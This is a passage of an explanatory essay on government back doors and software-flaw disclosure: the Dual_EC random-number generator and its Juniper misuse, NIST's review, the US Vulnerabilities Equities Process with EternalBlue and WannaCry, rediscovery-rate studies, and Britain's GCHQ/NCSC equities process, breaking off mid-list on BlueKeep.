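The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. If the current state is *s*, the generator outputs the *x*-coordinate of *sQ* with its first 16 bits removed. The *x*-coordinate of *sP* becomes the next state. This is secure as long as nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. But suppose that someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can predict the generator's output as follows:

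1. Capture one 30-byte output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them match a point on the curve, and one of these is *sQ* or its mirror image, which works equally well.
2. Multiply each candidate by *d*. For the right one, *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.
3. Take the *x*-coordinate of *sP*, which is the generator's next state.
4. Run the published formula forward from each candidate state and keep the one that matches the next few bytes. All later numbers, including the secret keys, now follow.

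If *d* were 3, the attacker would only have to add three copies of the captured point together. The actual value of *d* would be far too large to guess, but a designer can choose it first and then calculate the two points to match. Shumow and Ferguson tested the attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, using a *Q* they had chosen themselves. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state.

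### From standard to withdrawal

The NSA contributed Dual_EC to a committee that wrote standards for the American financial industry, and NIST based its own standard on the committee's work. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstruct what happened from drafts and from emails released under freedom of information law. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where *Q* had come from. Johnson replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key would be the secret number an attacker needs. Johnson added that there was another way to generate *Q*, but the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and told him not to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he had missed the significance of this.

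Committee members learned of the possible back door in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices using them needed government certification. NIST then added instructions for users generating their own points, but it advised against doing so, and its certification rules required the NSA's points.

Early in 2006, outside researchers showed that the generator's output was not properly random. The obvious remedy was to discard more bits from each output, which would also have made the back door impractical. Felten found that the NSA argued against the change and NIST yielded. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without correcting the bias.

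Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, gave their public warning in a short conference talk in August 2007. They said that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, and that they did not know whether the designer had the secret number. That November, Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought the warning to a wider public. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, and kept the algorithm.

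More than fifty certified products included the generator, although cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use it because it was thousands of times slower than its rivals. The security company RSA had made it the default in a widely licensed software library. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set this default.

By then the Snowden documents had revealed an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and to influence standards. The New York Times reported in September 2013 that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw. Within days NIST advised against using Dual_EC, and it withdrew its support in April 2014, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

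Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, gave a more innocent explanation. He said the agency wanted the generator certified for its own use, expected others to avoid something so slow and "ugly", and was happy for them to choose their own points. He also challenged critics to show that the attack worked in practice. Bernstein, his colleagues and other researchers did so in 2014, again using points they had chosen themselves. A small computer cluster broke a connection made with one of RSA's libraries in under three seconds, and one made with Microsoft's in about three hours.

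The NSA's silencing of Johnson and its payment to RSA are hard to reconcile with George's account. But no public document contains the secret number or proves that the NSA kept it. On NIST's expert panel, Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, while Lipner saw no clear signs of a deliberate attempt to undermine the algorithm.

### Misuse in Juniper products

A back door is easiest to justify if only its builder can use it, a condition the NSA calls "nobody but us". Events at Juniper Networks, a large American maker of network equipment, showed how that condition could fail.

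In 2008 Juniper added Dual_EC to its NetScreen devices, which companies and governments used to encrypt traffic between their offices. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) cites a former intelligence official and three Juniper employees, all unnamed, who said the Pentagon had made the algorithm a condition of some contracts. Some Juniper engineers had been worried about the algorithm. The Pentagon declined to discuss the matter.

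Juniper used its own *Q*, and later told customers that a second generator scrambled the output before use. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found a programming error that skipped the second generator. The release that introduced Dual_EC had also lengthened a random number that each device sent unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32, which is enough for the attack because it needs about 26.

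In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's systems and replaced its *Q* with one of their own. Anyone who knew the matching secret number could then decrypt customers' traffic. Ordinary testing could not have revealed the change, because the output looked just as random as before. Juniper did not announce the tampering until December 2015. Bloomberg attributed the intrusion to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to attributing attacks without conclusive evidence.

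The intruders only had to change a constant in a design that already had room for a back door, and they didn't need any secret from the NSA to do it. Since they could rewrite Juniper's software, they might have found another way to spy on its customers, and they did separately add a hidden password. But Checkoway and colleagues argue that building a comparable back door from scratch would have required much more extensive changes, which Juniper would have been more likely to notice.

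### What NIST's advisers concluded

Dual_EC suggests that moving work to a civilian agency is not enough to protect it. NIST, a civilian agency, had legal authority over the standard and still published the algorithm.

After the Snowden disclosures, NIST's director asked the agency's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to find out why NIST had included an algorithm that could have a back door. Seven experts, including Felten, Lipner and Preneel, examined documents and questioned staff, and the committee adopted its recommendations in July 2014. NIST staff admitted to "misplaced trust" in the NSA. They had asked whether they thought the algorithm had a back door, when they should have asked whether to include one that could.

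NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. Kelsey wrote in an early draft that the subject was at the "limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "one of the NSA guys". The financial committee's drafts were also hard for outsiders to obtain, and NIST kept poor records of the objections it received. The NSA was not responsible for all of this, and better staffing and a more public process might have kept Dual_EC out of the standard whatever the NSA intended.

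The committee accepted that NIST would keep consulting the NSA, but recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so it could assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted". It recommended that NIST ask for changes to any consultation requirement that limited its independence. Felten also compared the 1989 memorandum with its 2010 replacement, which had dropped the freeze on disputed standards but kept the joint review before publication. NIST said it would start naming the NSA as the source of anything the NSA contributed.

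The inquiry was limited because nobody from the NSA came to the panel's main meeting and the NSA was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST for release. Preneel called NIST "negligent" but could not tell whether it had been complicit.

### Open competitions

The committee also urged NIST to choose standards through open competitions where it could. NIST had already done this when it replaced DES. In 1997 it invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to submit designs, and it received fifteen. Over the next few years, the competitors publicly tried to break one another's ciphers. In 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. Preneel and Lipner both praised this contest and a later one for SHA-3, a method for making digital fingerprints of files.

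NIST used the same approach to prepare for quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic curve encryption if anyone builds a large enough one. It called for post-quantum replacements in 2016 and accepted 69 entries for the first round. Outsiders eliminated some of them. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke a version of one finalist, Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

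The NSA still takes part in this process. The law requires NIST to consult it, and the agency decides which of NIST's algorithms may protect classified information. It approved AES for this use in 2003, and in 2022 it told operators of classified systems to prepare for the post-quantum algorithms NIST had chosen. The NSA therefore has a reason to want these algorithms to be strong, though that does not rule out a weakness that the agency believes nobody else will find. Daniel Bernstein, one of the cryptographers who had traced the history of Dual_EC, sued NIST in 2022 for records of the NSA's role in the post-quantum contest.

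An open competition in 1974 might not have produced a stronger DES. IBM's team knew of differential cryptanalysis sixteen years before Biham and Shamir published it, so a contest might well have chosen a cipher that was vulnerable to it. Felten credits the NSA with correcting a weakness in SHA, an earlier fingerprinting standard. Public research has since grown enormously, but outsiders cannot know how far ahead the NSA remains.

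Outside cryptographers could not tell the NSA's good advice from its bad advice at the time. Both DES and Dual_EC contained unexplained numbers, and officials said there was nothing to worry about. The cryptographers were wrong to suspect the S-boxes in DES but probably right to suspect *Q* in Dual_EC. They were better at finding weaknesses that required no inside knowledge, such as the short DES key and the bias in Dual_EC's output.

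Felten suggested that NIST could easily have avoided the doubt about *Q* by generating the points in a public ceremony that left nobody able to learn the secret relation between them. He recommended a similar process for the elliptic curves in NIST's signature standard, because the NSA had supplied their starting values. Nobody has found a weakness in those curves, but one can't be ruled out. A ceremony would not have helped with DES, because IBM could not have proved in 1977 that the S-boxes were sound without publishing the attack they were built to resist.

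## The US process for keeping or disclosing software flaws

The weakness in Dual_EC was probably deliberate, but spies can also break into computers through programmers' mistakes. Security specialists call such a mistake a zero-day vulnerability if the software's maker does not know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once the maker releases a patch, spies can use the flaw only against people who have not installed the patch.

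Since 2010, US agencies have been supposed to take such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), as the NSA did with the Windows flaw it disclosed in 2020. Michael Daniel, formerly President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, and Jason Healey of Columbia University write in *After the Flood* (Daniel 2026) that the NSA's own hackers had wanted to report some flaws because they were so dangerous.

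### A secret policy

The first version of the process took effect on 16 February 2010 as a classified policy, the U.S. Government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities*. Several agencies already had their own procedures, but the government had no common one. The policy covered flaws that officials or contractors discovered, and flaws that companies or allied governments passed on. It generally barred agencies from telling outsiders about a flaw until the review was over, so the NSA's defensive staff could not simply call a manufacturer when they found one. Agencies could still warn the victims of an attack under way.

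For about three years, most agencies did not follow the policy. Daniel told Zero Day, for its article *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it knew about, and that it did so internally without bringing them to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

The public learned of the process in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in software that many websites used to encrypt traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, denied this. It added that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, which was "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". Two years later,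 a lawsuit led the government to release a partly redacted copy of the 2010 policy.

The Trump administration published a new charter in November 2017, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. Under the charter, the government should disclose a flaw unless it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter also exempts from the review process flaws that security researchers or incident responders intend to disclose quickly, which removes some of the delay that the 2010 policy had imposed on defenders.

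### From discovery to decision

An agency must submit a flaw if it is "newly discovered" and "not publicly known". A flaw is newly discovered if the government found it after 16 February 2010. It is not publicly known if the maker is unaware of it and no one has published the details. The 2010 policy expected agencies to volunteer older flaws that seemed especially dangerous, but did not oblige them to.

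The 2017 charter sets out these steps:

1. The agency that found the flaw sends a description to the VEP's secretariat "as soon as is practicable" and recommends keeping or disclosing it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with a stake in the decision have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, experts have seven business days to look for a consensus.
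4. The Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, ratifies the consensus or votes.
5. An agency that disagrees with the result has five business days to appeal through the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw tells the maker, within seven business days when possible. If the decision is to keep it, the board reconsiders every year.

The board has options between these two outcomes. It can limit how agencies use a flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or publish advice that protects users without revealing the flaw. An agency that sees someone else using a flaw the government has kept must report this immediately, and the other agencies must begin discussing it by the next business day.

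Two features of this timetable favour secrecy. The first step has no fixed deadline, and every later deadline depends on it. The flaw also stays secret during any appeal, whichever side brings it, so an agency that votes against disclosure and loses can still delay it by appealing.

### Who votes for defence

The NSA runs the secretariat. The 2010 policy gave the job to its Information Assurance Directorate, but the 2017 charter, written after the NSA21 merger, names only the NSA. The secretariat must be "neutral and independent" and has no vote of its own. It circulates the submissions, keeps the records and writes the annual report. A director on the National Security Council's staff oversees the process and can give the secretariat's work to another agency if that agency's head consents.

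The NSA also handles flaws in the cryptographic functions it has approved. Any agency that finds one must report it to the NSA, which takes charge of it and submits it for review. Since the NSA has approved AES and other NIST algorithms for classified use, this rule appears to cover much of the public encryption that civilian agencies rely on.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board:

| Member | Main interests in a flaw |
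|---|---|
| CIA; Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence collection |
| Defense | Intelligence and military operations, through the NSA and Cyber Command; also the protection of military networks |
| Justice | Criminal investigations, through the FBI |
| Homeland Security | Protection of civilian networks; also criminal investigations, through the Secret Service |
| Commerce; Energy; Treasury | The security of industry, power supplies and banks |
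| State; Office of Management and Budget | Foreign relations; the running of the civilian government |

Commerce, Energy and Treasury are the most natural votes for disclosing a flaw so that it can be fixed, and Homeland Security usually should be another. The civilian departments could in principle outvote the intelligence, military and law enforcement agencies, but they may defer to the agency that knows the flaw best, or want the intelligence gained by exploiting it. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of government surveillance, told Zero Day that the public does not know how often "offensive agencies" outvote defensive ones.

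The NSA's defensive staff have a weaker position than their expertise would suggest. The 2010 policy gave each department or agency a single board member, and the 2017 charter lists both the defensive and spying sides of the NSA under the Defense Department. If Defense still casts one vote, the NSA's defensive staff must win an argument with the agency's spies and Cyber Command before the department votes.

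Nobody from outside the government votes on whether to keep or disclose a flaw. The 2010 policy allowed the agencies to consult outside experts who had clearances or signed secrecy agreements, but civil liberties groups objected that no one on the board represented the public. The health department is not a regular member of the board, though it can ask to join a case that affects it.

### How the board weighs a flaw

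An annex to the charter lists what the board considers. On the defensive side, it considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely attackers are to "discover or acquire knowledge of" the flaw. It also considers whether disclosure would help, since the maker may never produce a patch, users may not install it, and attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs. To judge the case for keeping the flaw secret, the board considers its value for spying, military operations and police work, and whether the agencies could get the same results another way.

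The annex gives these considerations no weights. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubted that the board could estimate the risk well, because even Microsoft struggles to find out which medical devices or bank machines contain its code. If she is right, a department arguing for disclosure will often have only a rough estimate of the harm, while the NSA can point to intelligence it has already collected.

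The annex also has short sections on business and foreign relations, but these cover the loss of goodwill if others learned that the government had known about the flaw, not the harm to foreign companies or patients. A board member could raise that harm when discussing how widely people use the product, but the annex does not mention it directly.

### Flaws the board never reviews

The largest known gap concerns flaws that come with conditions. Agencies buy some of their hacking tools, and *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) cites a report that the FBI paid about $1 million for a way to unlock an iPhone. A flaw can escape review if the seller requires a non-disclosure agreement, if a foreign government shares it under a similar agreement, or if the NSA or another agency uses it in certain "sensitive operations". A classified annex defines these categories. Agencies must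 report the excluded flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there are.

The argument for the exemption is that sellers and allies might otherwise not share the flaws they find, and the government could then neither use them for intelligence nor warn anyone about them. But Zero Day points out that a seller requires a nondisclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that other buyers are especially likely to have, which would normally be a strong reason to disclose them.

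### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files. It needed no password and no mistake by the user, so an attacker could use it to spread from machine to machine. Former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years. They said that it had collected an extraordinary amount of intelligence, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft.

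In August 2016, the Shadow Brokers began releasing tools stolen from the NSA. According to the Post, the NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited after the agency learned of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

On 12 May a program called WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. WannaCry encrypted victims' files and displayed a demand for payment to unlock them. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

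Britain's National Audit Office, which audits public spending, measured the damage to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The attack disrupted at least 34 percent of the 236 trusts that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. It also infected 603 other NHS organisations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true number at more than 19,000. In five areas, patients had to travel further for emergency care. The damage would probably have been worse if a security researcher had not stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address that WannaCry checked before it ran.

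Defenders of the NSA reply that a patch had been available for 59 days before the attack. The auditors' findings largely support them. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had told trusts in March and April to install the patch, and every infected organisation could have protected itself with fairly simple measures. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The health department had no formal way of checking whether trusts had followed the advice.

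But if the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, hospitals would have had five years to install the patch instead of two months. Microsoft still supported the older Windows XP in 2012 and would have patched it too, whereas in 2017 it released no general patch for XP until WannaCry was already spreading. The criminals would also have had to write their own tool instead of copying one that a well-funded agency had spent years perfecting. The NSA would have lost the intelligence it gathered through the flaw, and outsiders cannot judge how much that was worth.

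The timing suggests that the VEP played little part in the original decision. If the NSA found the flaw before February 2010, it did not have to submit it. If it found the flaw in the next two or three years, Daniel's account implies that the NSA alone decided to keep it. The process could have reversed that decision in later years, once it was working, but the government has never said whether the board considered it.

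### How often someone else finds the same flaw

A flaw the government keeps can be stolen, as EternalBlue was, or someone else can find it independently. The yearly chance of independent discovery is the flaw's rediscovery rate. A low rate favours keeping flaws, because the government can use them for a long time with little risk that others will find them. Two groups of researchers published estimates of the rate in 2017 that differed by a factor of two or more.

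Ablon and Bogart, of the policy research organisation RAND, studied 207 exploits (working pieces of attack code) from 2002 to 2016, using details provided by a private team of hackers. They considered these fairly representative of what a sophisticated government might hold. For each year, they calculated the share of the team's secret flaws that outsiders had found and disclosed, then removed those flaws before calculating the next year's share. The median share was 5.7 percent a year. For 90-day periods, the median was under 1 percent.

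In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris instead used public and company records of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed. They counted how many serious flaws at least two different parties had reported. In their revised paper, there were 340 such flaws out of 2,679, or 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android.

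Their first version, published that July, had given 15 to 20 percent, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* compared with RAND's lower figure. Some of the apparent rediscoveries were duplicate reports from Google's automatic testing software, or several reports from the same person. Herr and colleagues also withdrew their suggestion that rediscovery of the government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-day vulnerabilities that attackers were using. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) explained that nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows what kinds of flaw the agencies keep.

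Differences in the data could explain some of the gap between the estimates. RAND studied flaws that specialists had turned into working exploits, mostly against Microsoft products and other closed software. Herr and colleagues studied open software, whose code anyone can inspect, and some of the flaws they counted may have been useless to attackers. Many of the people who report flaws to Google want rewards and may all look for the easier ones. RAND's sample is much smaller, however, and others cannot check it because the team that supplied it remains anonymous.

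### A worked example

Suppose that a flaw has a rediscovery rate of *p* a year. The chance that nobody finds it in one year is 1 − *p*. The chance that nobody finds it in *T* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *T* times, so the chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

At RAND's annual rate of 5.7 percent, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25 percent. The table compares this with the other study's figures.

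| Yearly rate | Basis | Chance of rediscovery within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, median year | 25% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 49% |
| 15% | Herr and colleagues, low end of the first version | 56% |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android only | 71% |

The more flaws a government keeps, the more likely it is that someone else will find at least one. If it keeps ten, each with RAND's low discovery rate, the chance of this happening within five years is about 95 percent, assuming the discoveries are independent.

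The formula assumes that the rate is the same every year, which does not fit Herr and colleagues' data well. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries that outsiders made in a year came in the first month. A flaw that survives its first few months may therefore be safer than the formula implies. Part of this pattern comes from the records themselves, because people have little reason to report a flaw once the maker has patched it.

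RAND's own data suggest that 25 percent is too low. Ablon and Bogart separately followed 127 of the exploits from the date of discovery and estimated that half would become public within 5.07 years. That corresponds to a steady rate of about 13 percent a year, almost exactly the revised figure from Herr and colleagues. The rate is higher because the 127 exploits exclude flaws that programmers had accidentally removed while rewriting code and flaws in products that nobody maintained any longer. Still, much of the apparent disagreement may depend on which of RAND's numbers one uses.

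Neither study measures how often hostile governments or criminals find flaws, which is what matters most to the VEP. These groups rarely announce their discoveries. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made a similar point about RAND's study, which measured how often flaws became public. Both studies may therefore underestimate the danger. They may also overstate it in some cases, because an honest researcher who finds a flaw will usually get it repaired.

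The risk of theft needs to be estimated separately from the risk of rediscovery. Herr and colleagues report that other attackers had already found and used only one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' 2017 release, and warn against generalising from so few. The other four reached criminals because the NSA failed to protect them. Theft can also expose a whole collection at once, while rediscovery usually exposes one flaw at a time.

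Ablon and Bogart thought their results could support either keeping flaws secret or disclosing them. If software contains so many flaws that an attacker can always find another, repairing one gives the public little protection. But if there is any chance that an enemy will find a flaw in a product that millions use, the possible harm may justify disclosing it immediately. The better choice probably varies by product. RAND found no feature of a flaw, such as its type or the system it affected, that reliably predicted how long it would stay secret.

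### The first public count

For years the government said it disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws that went through the VEP, but it didn't give the underlying numbers. The first count appeared in a one-page document, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which Senator Wyden published as the Biden administration was ending. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public. It disclosed 29 of them on first review, and the other ten after deciding in earlier years to keep them secret.

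The appendix does not give the number of flaws that the board reviewed, the number it decided to keep, or the number that were never reviewed. It also leaves out how long the government had held the ten older flaws and why it disclosed them. If the government had learned that attackers were using them, that would be valuable evidence about the rediscovery rate.

These gaps make the 90 percent claim impossible to check. If the board disclosed 90 percent of new submissions in 2023, and that came to 29 flaws, it would have received about 32 submissions and kept only three. Ten reversals in one year would then be surprisingly many, though the government may have received more submissions in the past. A percentage also treats all flaws alike, so a government that disclosed nine minor flaws and kept one as serious as EternalBlue could truthfully report a rate of 90 percent.

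The law also requires the office to state how many of the disclosed flaws makers had patched. The office answered that the number was "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect this information. Yet under the 2017 charter, an agency that discloses a flaw is supposed to follow up so that the board can judge whether the maker has done enough. Agencies may be doing this case by case without anyone totaling the results. Either way, the government cannot show how much its disclosures have protected the public.

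Congress's intelligence committees receive a classified report with the number of flaws submitted, excluded and disclosed. Wyden's office told Zero Day that even this report was not enough for proper oversight. The requirement to publish figures dates from 2018, but only those for 2023 were available when Zero Day covered the subject in early 2025. The government does not appear to have published a count for any later year.

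This reporting requirement is the only part of the VEP set by law. A president can change the rest, as long as the administration notifies the intelligence committees. Healey worried that the Trump administration, which had promised more offensive hacking, might reverse the presumption and keep flaws unless it had a reason to disclose them. In September 2026, he and Daniel argued that the growing number of flaws found by AI would require a different process. The board meets once a month, so even a few hundred more submissions a year would leave it little time to debate each one.

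## Britain's cyber security centre inside GCHQ

In 2016 Britain turned GCHQ's secretive defensive arm into a public agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), but left it inside GCHQ. It also leads Britain's version of the VEP, whereas the NSA runs the secretariat of the American one. The NCSC is therefore a good test of whether an intelligence agency can do risk work in public.

### From CESG to the NCSC

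GCHQ's defensive arm was the Communications-Electronics Security Group. It approved encryption equipment and advised government departments on protecting classified systems, and few people outside government had heard of it. Companies could also get advice from other bodies, including CERT-UK, a national incident team in the Cabinet Office. Robert Hannigan, GCHQ's director at the time, told The Cipher Brief that everybody, even the Bank of England, complained about having several sources of advice because the advice was not always consistent.

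The NCSC opened in October 2016. It took over CESG, CERT-UK and related work elsewhere, and brought in people from private companies to work alongside GCHQ's specialists. Its first chief executive was Ciaran Martin, who already ran GCHQ's cyber security work.

Hannigan said the government had tried "all sorts of different models" before putting the centre "where the skills and the data were". Most of the government's cyber specialists worked at GCHQ, which also held top secret data collected under warrant. He accepted that most useful data belonged to private companies and was not classified, but he saw a benefit in letting the same people study both kinds of data.

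The argument that the centre belonged in GCHQ because the skills were there is partly circular. GCHQ had the specialists because Britain had merged its separate communications security agency into GCHQ in the late 1960s and had not built a civilian equivalent of similar size since. But ministers who wanted a working centre quickly had to start with the staff they had. Keeping the centre in GCHQ also did not solve the old problem of pay. When Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, left, The Stack reported that private employers were offering technologists several times what the government could.

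Levy had defended the arrangement on other grounds, arguing in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that if the NCSC were separate, the intelligence agencies would still look for software flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them. A law could require GCHQ to show the flaws it finds to an outside body. American experience suggests this might not be enough, since the NSA alone reviewed the flaws it found for about three years after the VEP began.

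Critics pointed out that Martin ran the NCSC while also sitting on GCHQ's board and reporting to its director. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* quotes a report by a committee that had heard of "unresolved tensions" arising from the NCSC's place in GCHQ.

### How the UK Equities Process works

GCHQ and the NCSC first published their procedure for handling software flaws in November 2018, a year after the Trump administration published the VEP charter. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance powers, inspects the process. The Commissioner's office, IPCO, describes three decision-making bodies in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. A flaw can pass through these stages:

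1. Someone at GCHQ or elsewhere in government finds the flaw.
2. The Equities Technical Panel examines it. The panel's experts come from GCHQ, the NCSC, the other intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence, according to IPCO's report for 2018.
3. The Equity Board, a more senior group, considers the case and brings in other departments "as required". Its chair usually comes from the NCSC and always answers to the NCSC's chief executive.
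4. The Equities Oversight Committee checks that the process is working and can take cases that the board refers to it. The NCSC's chief executive chairs it.
5. The chief executive normally has the final say, but in exceptional cases can refer the decision to GCHQ's director and then to the Foreign Secretary.
6. If the decision is to disclose, GCHQ tells the maker and makes sure a fix exists before anyone publishes the flaw. If the decision is to keep it, officials review the case within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

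GCHQ presumes that it should disclose flaws. It may keep a flaw secret only if there is a "clear and overriding" national security benefit, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. Levy gave another reason for secrecy, that disclosure could sometimes make a product's users less safe. That might happen if attackers learned of a weakness that its maker could not repair. Officials ask how likely someone else is to find and exploit the flaw, which industries it would expose and how much damage an attacker could do. The intelligence need must also be current or expected soon, according to a GCHQ statement quoted in Punchline Gloucester's *GCHQ doesn’t always tell companies about vulnerable software*. This should stop the agency from collecting flaws for possible future use.

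On paper, the NCSC's defenders have far more power than the NSA's, because the NCSC leads two of the three British bodies. But the American board gives permanent seats to civilian departments such as Commerce and Energy, and Hannigan acknowledged that the British process did not involve the rest of government in the same way. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, praised the presumption of disclosure but objected that almost all the decision-makers seemed to come from the intelligence world. It wanted industry and non-governmental organisations to take part.

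The process also exempts flaws that the NSA has shared with GCHQ, as SecurityWeek pointed out, and the VEP likewise exempts flaws from GCHQ. If the NSA had passed the flaw behind EternalBlue to GCHQ, for example, the British bodies would not have considered whether to disclose it, even though British hospitals were running the affected software.

Hannigan said that both countries released more than 90 percent of the flaws they found. Neither he nor GCHQ gave the underlying numbers, so the British figure is as hard to interpret as the American one.

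### What the Commissioner found

When GCHQ published the process, its director asked the Commissioner to oversee it, at first on a voluntary basis. The inspectors saw individual decisions, watched the Equity Board at work and persuaded GCHQ to make changes. SecurityWeek had doubted that the oversight would achieve much, because the law forbids the Commissioner to jeopardise an intelligence operation.

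After two visits in 2019, IPCO reported that GCHQ was making "careful, evidence-based decisions" about individual flaws. But it questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of these decisions over time.

Each decision to keep a flaw secret may look sensible on its own, but the risk that someone else will find or steal one grows with the number kept, as it does for the US government. Several of the flaws might also affect the same hospitals or power stations, which would then face a combined risk that nobody had weighed.

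IPCO also asked GCHQ to refer to the NCSC's cyber risk assessments in its decisions where they were relevant. The inspectors repeated the request a year later in the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2020*. The NCSC led the process and knew a great deal about the threats to Britain, but officials had not always included that knowledge in the written case for keeping a flaw secret or disclosing it.

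The 2020 inspection found that GCHQ's decisions were sound but that an outsider could not tell from the records how officials had reached them. GCHQ fixed this, and IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2021* describes the new records as clear and comprehensive. IPCO's accounts of the process for 2020, 2021 and 2022 do not mention whether GCHQ had begun to assess aggregate risk.

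Ministers were less involved in the process. In 2019 IPCO was still waiting for GCHQ to send its first annual report on the process to the Foreign Secretary, who has a legal duty to consider the security of telecommunications. It was also uncertain whether the process covered flaws that other public bodies had found or acquired. GCHQ runs the process for the whole government, but inspectors asked in January 2022 how it made sure that it considered those flaws, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2022*.

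The oversight became a legal duty on 8 December 2022 under the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022*. The Commissioner must now review the process through audits, inspections and investigations, and GCHQ can no longer end this oversight by withdrawing its invitation. The regulations do not give the Commissioner power to reverse decisions.

A dispute with the Foreign Office shows why legal powers matter. After an inspection in 2023, the department refused to show the Commissioner documents about certain overseas operations, the first such refusal by any public authority. It handed them over in September 2024, after a change of Foreign Secretary and a formal demand, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). In April 2020, GCHQ suspended some internal checks on surveillance data because of pandemic staff shortages,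 and the Commissioner did not learn the full extent until July.

In the 2024 report, IPCO also said that it had asked GCHQ and MI5, the domestic security service, to account for their memory sticks, tablets and laptops. Both were unable to find a considerable number, some of which may have held top secret material. Most were encrypted or needed a PIN, and IPCO did not suggest that they held software flaws. The finding still matters because an agency that wants to keep flaws secret for years has to protect them from theft throughout, which the NSA failed to do with EternalBlue.

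IPCO received no extra money for overseeing the Equities Process or for several other new duties, and the government cut its budget for 2025–26 by about 4 percent. The Commissioner warned that further cuts might mean fewer or shallower inspections.

### The BlueKeep disclosure

In May 2019 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw known as BlueKeep, which the NCSC had reported to the company. An attacker could use the flaw to take complete control of a computer without logging in. It did not affect Windows 8 or 10, but Microsoft thought it serious enough to patch Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which the company no longer supported.

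Intelligence agencies prize such flaws because they open well-defended systems. Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ’s Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, set out three possible explanations for the disclosure:

- GCHQ found the flaw and reported it without using it.
- GCHQ found the flaw and used it for spying, then reported it after learning that an adversary had it too.
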